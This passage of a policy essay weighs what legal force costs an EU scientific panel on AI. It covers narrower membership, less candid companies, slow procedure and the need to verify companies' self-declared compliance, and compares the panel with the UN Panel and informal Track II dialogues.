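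### What legal force costs

The panel's legal powers narrow its membership. A European regulator has good reasons to want mostly European advisers and to exclude people who work for the companies it may fine. But engineers at those companies often know the most about unreleased models, and company staff can attend the Singapore meetings or an IDAIS dialogue. The nationality rule also makes the panel less suited to persuading governments elsewhere, because an official in Beijing or Washington could dismiss its findings as European policy more easily than the UN Panel's.

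The threat of a fine could also make companies less candid. An engineer who describes a near miss to a panel member may be supplying evidence against her employer, so the employer's lawyers will want to approve what she says. Members' promises of confidentiality don't solve this, because the information may still reach the regulator. A Track II meeting can offer better protection if everyone respects its rules.

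But companies also give vague answers when nobody can fine them, as they did in the Hiroshima reports. Herbosch (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. He argues that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Herbosch is on the panel, so he isn't a detached observer, but his point suggests that gaps in the law could reduce disclosure as much as its penalties do.

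Formal procedure also takes time. The UN Panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face breach about two months after OpenAI disclosed it, and did not have to argue about whether testing fell within its remit. The Commission was still reading replies in December. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was trying to obtain facts that the companies had not volunteered and may have to defend its conclusions in court. Even so, a developer can release several new models in the time it takes to investigate one.

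A body without legal force avoids most of these drawbacks, but a company can ignore it. OpenAI did not have to answer the UN Panel's brief or change anything because of it. If the AI Office had been in the same position, it would have had to settle for documents it considered insufficient. I would accept the delay and the lawyers for a leak of medical records, where the victims can't protect themselves and may never learn what happened. An unofficial meeting may get more honest answers in an early exchange about a fault that nobody yet understands.

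A regulator that can legally compel answers also needs a way to check whether they are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups warned that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models scored in tests. Members of the scientific panel could do some of that testing if the Commission appointed them.
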